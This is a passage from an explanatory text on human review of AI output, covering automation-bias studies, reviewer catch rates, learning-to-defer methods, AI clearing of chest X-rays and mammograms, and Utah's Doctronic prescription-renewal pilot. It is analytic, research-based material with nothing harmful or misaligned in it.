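The shop's staged release depends on employees who read the assistant's drafts and correct them. Many organizations rely on the same safeguard, as Utah does when physicians review AI prescription renewals. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 answers and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. If a reviewer catches 95% of the errors, 5 reach customers, compared with 40 if she catches 60%. The catch rate, written as d in the earlier rule for admitting tasks, can matter as much as the model's own error rate.

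A reviewer can catch an error only if she knows enough to recognize it and has the information that reveals it, such as the date of the order. She also needs time to look, and she has to stay attentive after hundreds of correct answers. An employee who knows the returns policy by heart may still approve a draft that wrongly says "60 days" if she is skimming 400 drafts in one morning.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

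Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In it, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases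 that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

The comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help. But NEJM Clinician, a journal for practicing doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors than inexperienced ones, but they can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct; 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3%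 to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Other studies found much less harm. In a crossover trial of an AI system for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. The readers did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they might have got some of those cases wrong without the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those switches and abandoned a right answer in 38.

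The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An organization therefore can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as reviewers in someone else's trial.

The way a model presents its answer may affect how often reviewers accept its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time if the model had listed five possibilities in order, but about 30% of the time if it had given a single diagnosis or reasoned step by step. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage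 points more accurate than those without AI, but that version of the model was right more often than the other two. On cases where all versions were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, so it is not clear that it helps people catch errors.

### Knowledge, information and time

Programming allows a clearer test of review, because researchers can check whether the final code works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed short Python tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants were told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

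Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while beginners fixed 17%. The kind of defect mattered even more than the programmer's knowledge, with success rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An overall catch rate can therefore hide a type of error that reviewers rarely notice.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure made larger mistakes but did not give in to wrong advice more often.

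A careful reviewer with plenty of time can still lack the necessary information. The shop's reviewer cannot tell from a draft whether the customer's desk arrived last week, and a lawyer has to look up a citation to learn that the case is fake. Even when reviewers have the information, it may not change their minds. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. The physicians treated the patients and saw results that contradicted the sorting, but struggled to learn from them.

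### Why a more accurate model can be harder to check

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that it affects trained radiologists and airport security officers. Making people wait before they answer does not eliminate it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain what the searcher is looking for. This research concerns searching images, so it is only indirect evidence about reading text, but people who check a good model's output are also looking for something rare.

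People also trust an AI more after it succeeds. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In their experiment, programmers who had just seen an obvious failure fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of seeing a failure fades quickly.

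The remaining errors may also be harder to recognize. If an upgrade removes the misspelled names and impossible dates, reviewers are left with plausible answers that misapply a rule.

Suppose a new model cuts the shop's error rate from 1% to 0.2%, so 10,000 answers contain 20 errors instead of 100. If the reviewer still catches 95%, only one gets through. If her catch rate falls to 60%, eight get through, more than the five she missed with the old model. The upgrade leaves customers worse off if her catch rate falls below 75%. Review also looks like a poorer use of her time with the new model. At two minutes an answer, reading all 10,000 takes about 333 hours. At a 95% catch rate, that is 3.5 hours for each error she catches with the old model and 17.5 with the new one.

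### Choosing between the model and a person

A system can send each case to either the model or a person, whichever is more likely to get it right, instead of having a person check everything. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called this learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. Chow's rule, described earlier, applies a fixed penalty for declining a case, however well the next person would handle it. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the person's expected error on the case. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment. It should normally decline such cases, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

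Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the fewest errors result from deferring whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. Their framework also allows a charge for the person's time. If that time costs c and an error costs L, the system should defer when:

P(person is right) − P(model is right) > c/L

If an employee's time costs $5 per question and an error costs $100, having the employee answer is worth the money only when the employee's accuracy is more than five percentage points higher than the model's. If the model is right on 97% of questions about delivery and the employee on 99%, the model should answer them. If the model is right on 85% of questions about damaged goods and the employee on 95%, those questions should go to the employee.

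To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the answers the model can choose, and use records of the expert's past decisions to teach it when to defer. Learning to answer and to defer together lets a small model specialize in cases the expert finds hard. Many of the experts in these early experiments were simulated.

Google DeepMind (2023) applied the idea to medical images with a system called CoDoC, which learns from a diagnostic model's confidence scores when to accept the model's reading and when to defer to a clinician. On a large set of UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without changing the rate of missed cancers. The test was hypothetical and used past images, so it didn't affect any clinician's decisions.

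Later work supports the idea that people and models have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early liver fibrosis. A system that chose between them cut the number of cases radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

But choosing either the model's answer or the expert's can waste information. Suppose a customer may return a desk only if it arrived within the past 30 days and is damaged. The assistant knows the delivery date, and an employee has seen photographs of the damage. They need to combine what they know to settle the case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses an artificial task to demonstrate this problem, with the model and the expert each seeing one of two relevant features. Even a system that picked the right answer whenever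 either of them gave it still made mistakes that combining the features could have avoided.

Most of these methods also assume that the expert stays the same. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out that the expert working with the system may not be the one whose decisions trained it. The same person may also become less accurate during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) models changes caused by fatigue and other factors, and reports better team performance than standard methods on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. Data from real working sessions would be a stronger test.

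### When a cautious model escalates too much

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000 questions a day and one employee spends eight hours on the ones it escalates. If it escalates 15%, she has 3.2 minutes for each. If the shop raises the abstention threshold and the assistant escalates 40%, she has only 1.2 minutes for each, even though escalated questions are harder than average. Escalating more questions could therefore increase errors.

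Small differences between models can greatly change how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review on 39.2% of cases and the other on 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

Better estimates of uncertainty can reduce the number of cases people have to review. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) used them to cut the share of patients deferred to a human from 69% to 36% when diagnosing fluid around the lungs, with no loss on their measure of diagnostic performance.

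Abstention can also change how people judge the cases they receive. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found in an experiment with clinicians that withholding uncertain AI predictions reduced harm overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians wrongly ruled out a condition. A developer should therefore measure how well people handle escalated cases as well as how many they receive.

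### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight rest on an untested assumption that people can provide it. If they cannot, the requirement creates a false sense of security, helps agencies and vendors justify faulty systems, and leaves reviewers to take the blame. Green proposes that agencies show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and submit that evidence to public review.

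The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone.

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 9.0% of a sample of the US public and 3.9% of cadets at the West Point military academy followed incorrect AI advice. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice. If the shop's reviewer wrongly rejected 2% of the 9,900 correct answers, she would spoil or delay 198 of them, about twice the number of errors the assistant made.

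The strongest counterexample is *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial of the medical model AMIE. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. When they supervised the model, they identified most hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists reported, not any they missed.

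Green's demand for evidence is easier to meet than it may seem, because an organization can measure its reviewers.

### Measuring reviewers

Asking reviewers how confident they are is not enough to reveal the errors they missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where programmers missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The shop can instead plant known errors among the drafts and count how many the reviewer catches. If she catches 60 of 100, her true catch rate for such errors is probably between 50% and 70%. If she catches all 60 of 60, she probably misses no more than about 5%, by the rule of three. If she approves a planted error, software must remove it before it reaches a customer. The shop should also count the correct drafts she rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything would pass a test that contained only errors.

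Airports use a similar method. Their scanners add images of weapons to the scans of travelers' bags and tell the officer afterward that the image was a test. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets can also improve attention. In one of their experiments, students found 68.0% of rare letters normally and 75.6% when the researchers added planted targets with feedback. But in another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. If the shop plants only wrong dates, its reviewer may get better at spotting those but no better at spotting a misapplied rule.

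Comparing the errors found by two reviewers working separately can give an estimate of the total, without anyone planting errors. Suppose one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so her 50 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 100. If some errors are hard for both reviewers to find, the true total is higher.

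### Getting more from the same reviewers

In a blind second reading, a person forms a judgment before seeing the model's. This matters because, as *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues, the most dangerous failures occur when people defer to a wrong output and repeat the model's error. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared separate readings of chest X-rays from 920 emergency patients, using CT scans to establish the right answer. The AI system found 90.8% of collapsed lungs, an emergency physician found 50.8%, and at least one of the two found 98.5%. Both readers missed the same 22.4% of nodules and masses, close to the 25% expected if their misses were unrelated.

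Acting on every finding by either reader also produced more false alarms, and the study combined the readings afterward instead of testing a real team. A second full reading takes more work than a quick approval. Having one person look twice takes less work than adding a second reader. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening first read each mammogram without the AI's marks, then with any marks it had made.

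Fatigue doesn't affect automatic checks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers readily recognized that code was faulty when it failed an automatic check. The shop could have software compare every deadline in a draft with the order record, so the reviewer can focus on questions that software can't settle.

She can then concentrate on cases where she adds information, such as a complaint with photographs or a promise a colleague made by phone. Suppose the mechanical check catches 50 of the 100 errors in 10,000 answers, and 40 of the other 50 are among 2,000 answers that call for human judgment. If the reviewer reads only those 2,000, she can spend ten minutes on each instead of two. If she catches 80% of their errors, 18 errors remain, compared with 40 if she had read all 10,000 answers and caught 60% of the 100 errors. The shop would still need to check a random sample of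 the other 8,000, because it may have misjudged where the errors are.

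## What has medicine learned from giving AI bounded tasks?

Hospitals and regulators have tried two ways of limiting what an AI system does so that it can finish some cases without a person. Radiology departments have used a form of selective prediction, letting software clear the images least likely to show disease while radiologists read the rest. Utah has used a whitelist, allowing an AI system to renew prescriptions only for listed drugs.

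### Clearing normal chest X-rays

In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) studied chest X-rays of 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Two radiologists labeled 1,231 of the images "remarkable" (showing something abnormal) and the other 730 "unremarkable". A commercial program estimated the probability that each image was remarkable. The researchers could clear more images by accepting a higher probability, but this lowered the program's sensitivity, the share of remarkable images it flagged. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded sensitivity.

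| Sensitivity | Unremarkable images cleared | Remarkable images cleared by mistake | Mistakes as a share of all cleared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 25 | 6.1% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% almost doubles the number of unremarkable images that nobody has to read. Lowering it further to 98% clears only 41 more unremarkable images, along with about 13 remarkable ones, so nearly a quarter of the extra images are cleared by mistake.

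The program's misses were also more serious on average than those of radiologists. The researchers compared them at a threshold where the program missed 158 remarkable images, the same number as the hospitals' original reports. A radiologist who did not know which reader had missed each finding then graded the misses. The program had 27 critical misses and the original reports had 14. Critical misses were serious enough to justify, for example, an immediate call to the patient's doctor. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Louis Plesner explains that the program, unlike radiologists, does not consider the patient's situation.

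In the expected-value formula, this means L, the loss from an uncaught error, was higher for the program than for the radiologists. Plesner concludes that software must be more sensitive than radiologists before it clears images alone. The original reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%, and the program had no more critical misses than those reports when its sensitivity was 95.4% or higher.

In one case, the threshold determined whether the program would flag an X-ray showing a tumor. The patient was a 67-year-old woman whose tumor looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The original report mentioned it, and she was referred for a CT scan. The program would have cleared her X-ray at 98% sensitivity but flagged it at 99%. The study used old images, so its results did not affect anyone's care. Plesner called for a trial in live use before hospitals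 adopt the method widely.

### Software in use at two NHS trusts

Two NHS trusts in England, in Somerset and in Calderdale and Huddersfield, were already using another program to clear X-rays requested by family doctors. In *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues examined 4,654 X-rays taken there over six weeks. For the study, they adjusted the program's thresholds so that it cleared 20% of the images, or 930.

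Radiologists found that 36 of the 930 cleared images (3.9%) did not meet the study's definition of normal. Ten showed long-standing bone features, such as old rib fractures, and nine were poor-quality images. The radiologists considered none of the 36 clinically significant. If their judgments were right, the rate of significant misses among cleared images is probably below about 0.3%, by the rule of three.

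A radiologist checked every cleared image, 99.3% of them within 24 hours. The program returned its results in about seven seconds, so doctors could act quickly and still receive a correction by the next day. This resembles the review-afterward stage of the furniture shop's plan, and it saves radiologists less time than clearing images with no check.

The study has some weaknesses. The researchers worked for or held stock in behold.ai, which makes the program. One radiologist did 84% of the checks. Nobody checked the images that the program did not clear, so the study can't show what share of abnormal X-rays the program missed.

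### Why the error rate among cleared images is not enough

The share of abnormal images missed matters most when disease is rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays without a radiologist. The table gives percentages for three of these studies, calculated from their counts.

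| Setting | Images that were abnormal | Images cleared | Errors among cleared images | Abnormal images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Hospital patients, Netherlands | 13.5% | 53.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |

The error rates among cleared images were almost the same in India and the Emirates, but the program in India missed a third of all abnormal images. A program that cleared every image in the Indian study without examining any would have been wrong on only 0.3% of them. A hospital that only capped selective risk at 1% could therefore approve a useless program. The hospital also needs to limit the share of sick patients that the program may clear.

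Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice, but their review contains reasons for caution. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective (planned in advance and following new cases), and five had a high risk of bias. Vasilev's team also ran the only large study under real-world conditions, which covered 575,549 X-rays in Russia. The software reportedly cleared 54.8% of images, missed 290 abnormal ones and raised no false alarms. If so, every X-ray it didn't clear was abnormal, which means about 45% of the people screened had abnormal X-rays. The usual range is 1% to 20%, according to the review.

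### Clearing exams in breast screening

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, gives stronger evidence because it compared clearing by AI with ordinary reading on the same exams. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024.

Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam. Under the AI strategy, a program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10 and cleared those that scored 7 or lower. Two radiologists read the rest with the program's help. Most of the detailed counts below come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial.

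| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared by software alone | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy reduced reading work by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers than standard reading. The gain came from the exams that the program did not clear, where radiologists working with it found 54 cancers that the standard readers missed, and missed 13 that the standard readers found. The cleared exams included 11 cancers that the standard readers found.

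If the hospital had cleared the same exams but given radiologists no help with the rest, it would have found about 187 cancers instead of 198. That is 5.6% fewer, slightly more than the 5% loss allowed in the trial's design. The case for clearing exams therefore depends on also helping radiologists with the remaining ones. A hospital with enough radiologists might find even more cancers by having them read every exam with the program's help, though the trial did not test this.

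Recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had allowed for. Their noninferiority test checked whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, a relative difference of 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 9.0% to 20.6%, so even the lowest plausible increase was above the margin. The trial's abstract states that the recall rate "was not noninferior", but Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* mistakenly reports the opposite.

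The AI strategy would recall about 220 more women to find the 30 extra cancers. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the others. Whether the additional recalls are worthwhile depends on how the screening program weighs earlier detection against anxiety, further imaging and biopsies.

### Misses by type of image

Some women in the trial had ordinary digital mammograms, and others had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture of the breast. Nine of the 11 known cancers among cleared exams were in tomosynthesis exams. The numbers of cleared exams of each type below are estimated from the reported reductions in workload.

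| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| All exams | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Exams cleared | About 10,760 | About 9,150 |
| Known cancers among them | 2 | 9 |
| Miss rate | About 1 in 5,400 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 95% confidence interval, per 10,000 cleared exams | 0.2 to 6.7 | 4.5 to 18.7 |

The measured miss rate was about five times higher for tomosynthesis, but these counts are very small. One more cancer among the cleared mammograms would have raised their miss rate by half. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This suggests a real difference, but a hospital should not rely on the exact ratio.

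The difference may also come partly from the radiologists. The trial could count a cancer as missed by the program only if the standard readers found it. If radiologists see subtle cancers more easily in tomosynthesis, they will find more of the cancers the program missed there. Either way, one threshold may not suit both types of image, just as one threshold did not suit both the English and Polish questions to the leave assistant. A hospital could send more tomosynthesis exams to radiologists until it has better data.

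The 11 known cancers are a minimum, because the standard readers must have missed some too. Screening programs often learn of such misses from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. AITIC could not assess interval cancers because of its paired design.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. But radiologists still read every exam, so the trial supports using AI to help radiologists, not letting it clear exams without them.

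*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies published through 2025. It similarly concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for sorting exams, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. On average, AI systems gave a randomly chosen exam with cancer a higher score than one without cancer 89% of the time. In a new screening program, that figure could plausibly fall anywhere from 73% to 96%, so each program needs to test the software on its own exams.

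Monitoring becomes harder once a hospital's radiologists stop reading the exams that the AI clears. If one in 1,800 of those exams contains a cancer that radiologists could find, as in AITIC, they would have to read about 5,400 of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding even one such cancer. Matching cleared exams with later cancer diagnoses would take less work, but the hospital might wait years for the results.

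### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, the health technology company Doctronic launched an AI system that renews prescriptions for Utah residents. Each renewal costs $4, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing and professional conduct rules against the service for 12 months. Patients can still sue the company if the system harms them.

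The process has five steps:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label, and software checks the name and drug.
3. The system searches a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent changes in health and laboratory tests.
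5. It either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The agreement works much like an operational design domain:

| Part of the domain | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Permitted drugs | 192 drugs on an attached list |
| Exclusions | Controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment |
| Repeat use | A limited number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician |
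| Escalation triggers | A newer prescription with a different dose or schedule; a case outside medical guidelines; conflicting information; signs of complications; a request from the patient or pharmacist |

Some of these boundaries are clear enough for software to check easily, such as whether a drug is on the list or whether the dose has changed. Others depend on judgment. The agreement requires escalation when a case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, but does not state the thresholds.

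### One list, very different risks

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* describes the listed drugs as maintenance medications and excludes injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the Utah pilot also excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory monitoring.

The list in the signed agreement does not fit that description well. It includes two anticoagulants, apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent dangerous blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Doctors normally check the kidney function of patients taking either one. The list also includes flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can trigger dangerous ones in some patients with heart disease. The agreement requires the AI to ask whether patients have had the appropriate laboratory tests.

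Vitamin E and folic acid are on the same list as flecainide. Renewing vitamin E for someone who no longer needs it will rarely do much harm, while renewing flecainide after a patient's heart disease has worsened could be fatal. The consequences of a mistake differ too much for renewing these drugs to be treated as one class of task.

Leaving every high-risk drug off the list could also harm patients, because someone who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke while waiting for an appointment. The state and Doctronic therefore need to compare the risk of a wrong renewal with the risk of a delay, and the answer may differ from drug to drug.

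### What 250 patients can establish

The agreement reduces review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In the third phase, the company also analyzes escalated cases every quarter and reviews the system's performance every year.

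By the rule of three, 250 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1.2%. The 250 patients average 1.3 per drug across 192 drugs. If flecainide accounted for one renewal in 500, the chance that none of them took it would be about 60%. If there were no errors among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the bound would fall to about 0.24%, but we would still expect only two or three of those patients to take flecainide.

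MedBound Times reports that physicians will review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total. The difference is large because the list has nine classes. The class that contains the anticoagulants has only five drugs, so 250 patients in that class would average 50 per drug.

Random checks in the third phase will be slow to detect rare errors. By the rule of three, physicians would need about 3,000 checks to find an error that affects one renewal in 1,000, and the system would have handled 30,000 to 60,000 renewals by then. Physicians would use the same time better by checking a larger share of anticoagulant renewals than of vitamin renewals.

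The agreement also sets no numerical pass mark for moving from one phase to the next, though it lists measures such as the share of requests approved and how often physicians agree with the AI. The state can end the agreement at any time, but without a pass mark, officials and the company may decide that a disappointing result is good enough.

Doctronic's application also offered little direct evidence about renewals. It cited a study, coauthored by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for years.

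### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians supported renewal in 97% of cases.

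For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, and the reviewing physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, and only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, and neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI escalates, and the physician agrees | 193 |
| AI escalates, and the physician considers it too cautious | 87 |

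The method behind the 97% figure favored the AI. Second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so their reviews could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. They might have questioned some of the other 655 renewals if they had reviewed those too. Automation bias may also have raised agreement.

Physicians also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that many of the disputed cases were hard to decide. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after launch, says the disagreements reported by then carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, though the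 office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

These results come from a small sample, and the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Agreement between the AI and a physician also cannot reveal mistakes they both make. If a patient doesn't mention a poor kidney test result, both may approve a renewal that the full medical record would have ruled out. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing records. The state's slides list improved requirements for records among the changes to the pilot.

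### The dispute over suspension

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter from 11 members, it complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, because patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

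The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and help evaluate future proposals.

The state's reply is a good argument against an emergency suspension, because a system that cannot send a prescription without a physician's approval adds little immediate danger. But it doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when a patient may receive the drug before anyone has reviewed the decision. The American College of Physicians (2026) made this distinction in a June letter to the board. The college argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and it opposed autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows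 that they are safe and effective.

Separate pass marks for different groups of drugs would settle part of this dispute. For example, before ending advance review of anticoagulant renewals, the state could require 300 of them without a serious error, which would put the error rate below about 1%. It could accept less evidence for vitamins. The board could help decide which errors count as serious and which patients the trial must include.

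Federal regulation is also unsettled. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts believe the system falls under the FDA's authority, while Doctronic considers it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

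The pilot has moved more slowly than some people expected. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, predicted that the pilot would "swiftly" become one of medicine's first large deployments of an autonomous AI agent. In July, ABC News reported that the company expected full automation soon. But seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing the AI's decisions. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year beyond its original term, which ended in October 2026.

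### Scope creep

Scope creep is the gradual expansion of a system's work beyond the tasks for which there is good evidence. It can happen without anyone making an obviously reckless decision, because each step may look only slightly riskier than the last.

Doctronic executives told Fierce Healthcare that they hope to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe, and that they can "tune the system" to approve more requests. One founder told ABC News that he envisions AI ordering tests and analyzing the results. Utah has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. Yesil (2026), a physician, reports in the blog post *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that other companies in the state's program are moving into refills for chronic disease and first prescriptions for acne.

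Writing a first prescription is a different task from renewing one, even if the drug is the same. When an AI renews a prescription, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has some experience of taking it. A first prescription has none of these protections, so a good record on renewals would be weak evidence that the AI can write first prescriptions safely.

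The agreement does contain safeguards against scope creep. Doctronic may not renew unlisted drugs, and the office's director must approve in writing any change to the company's proposal. According to the state's slides, one drug has also been removed from the list, which narrows the pilot's scope.

Doctronic would need new evidence to approve more requests, even if the list stayed the same. Physicians considered about 31% of the AI's escalations too cautious, or 87 of every 1,000 requests. Lowering the threshold to approve these could raise the approval rate from 72% to about 81%. Patients would wait less, but the additional approvals would come from cases the system had flagged as doubtful. Doctronic would need about 3,450 requests to collect 300 such cases, and physicians should review all 300 before the company stops escalating cases like them.

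## Which legal tasks can tolerate a model's errors?

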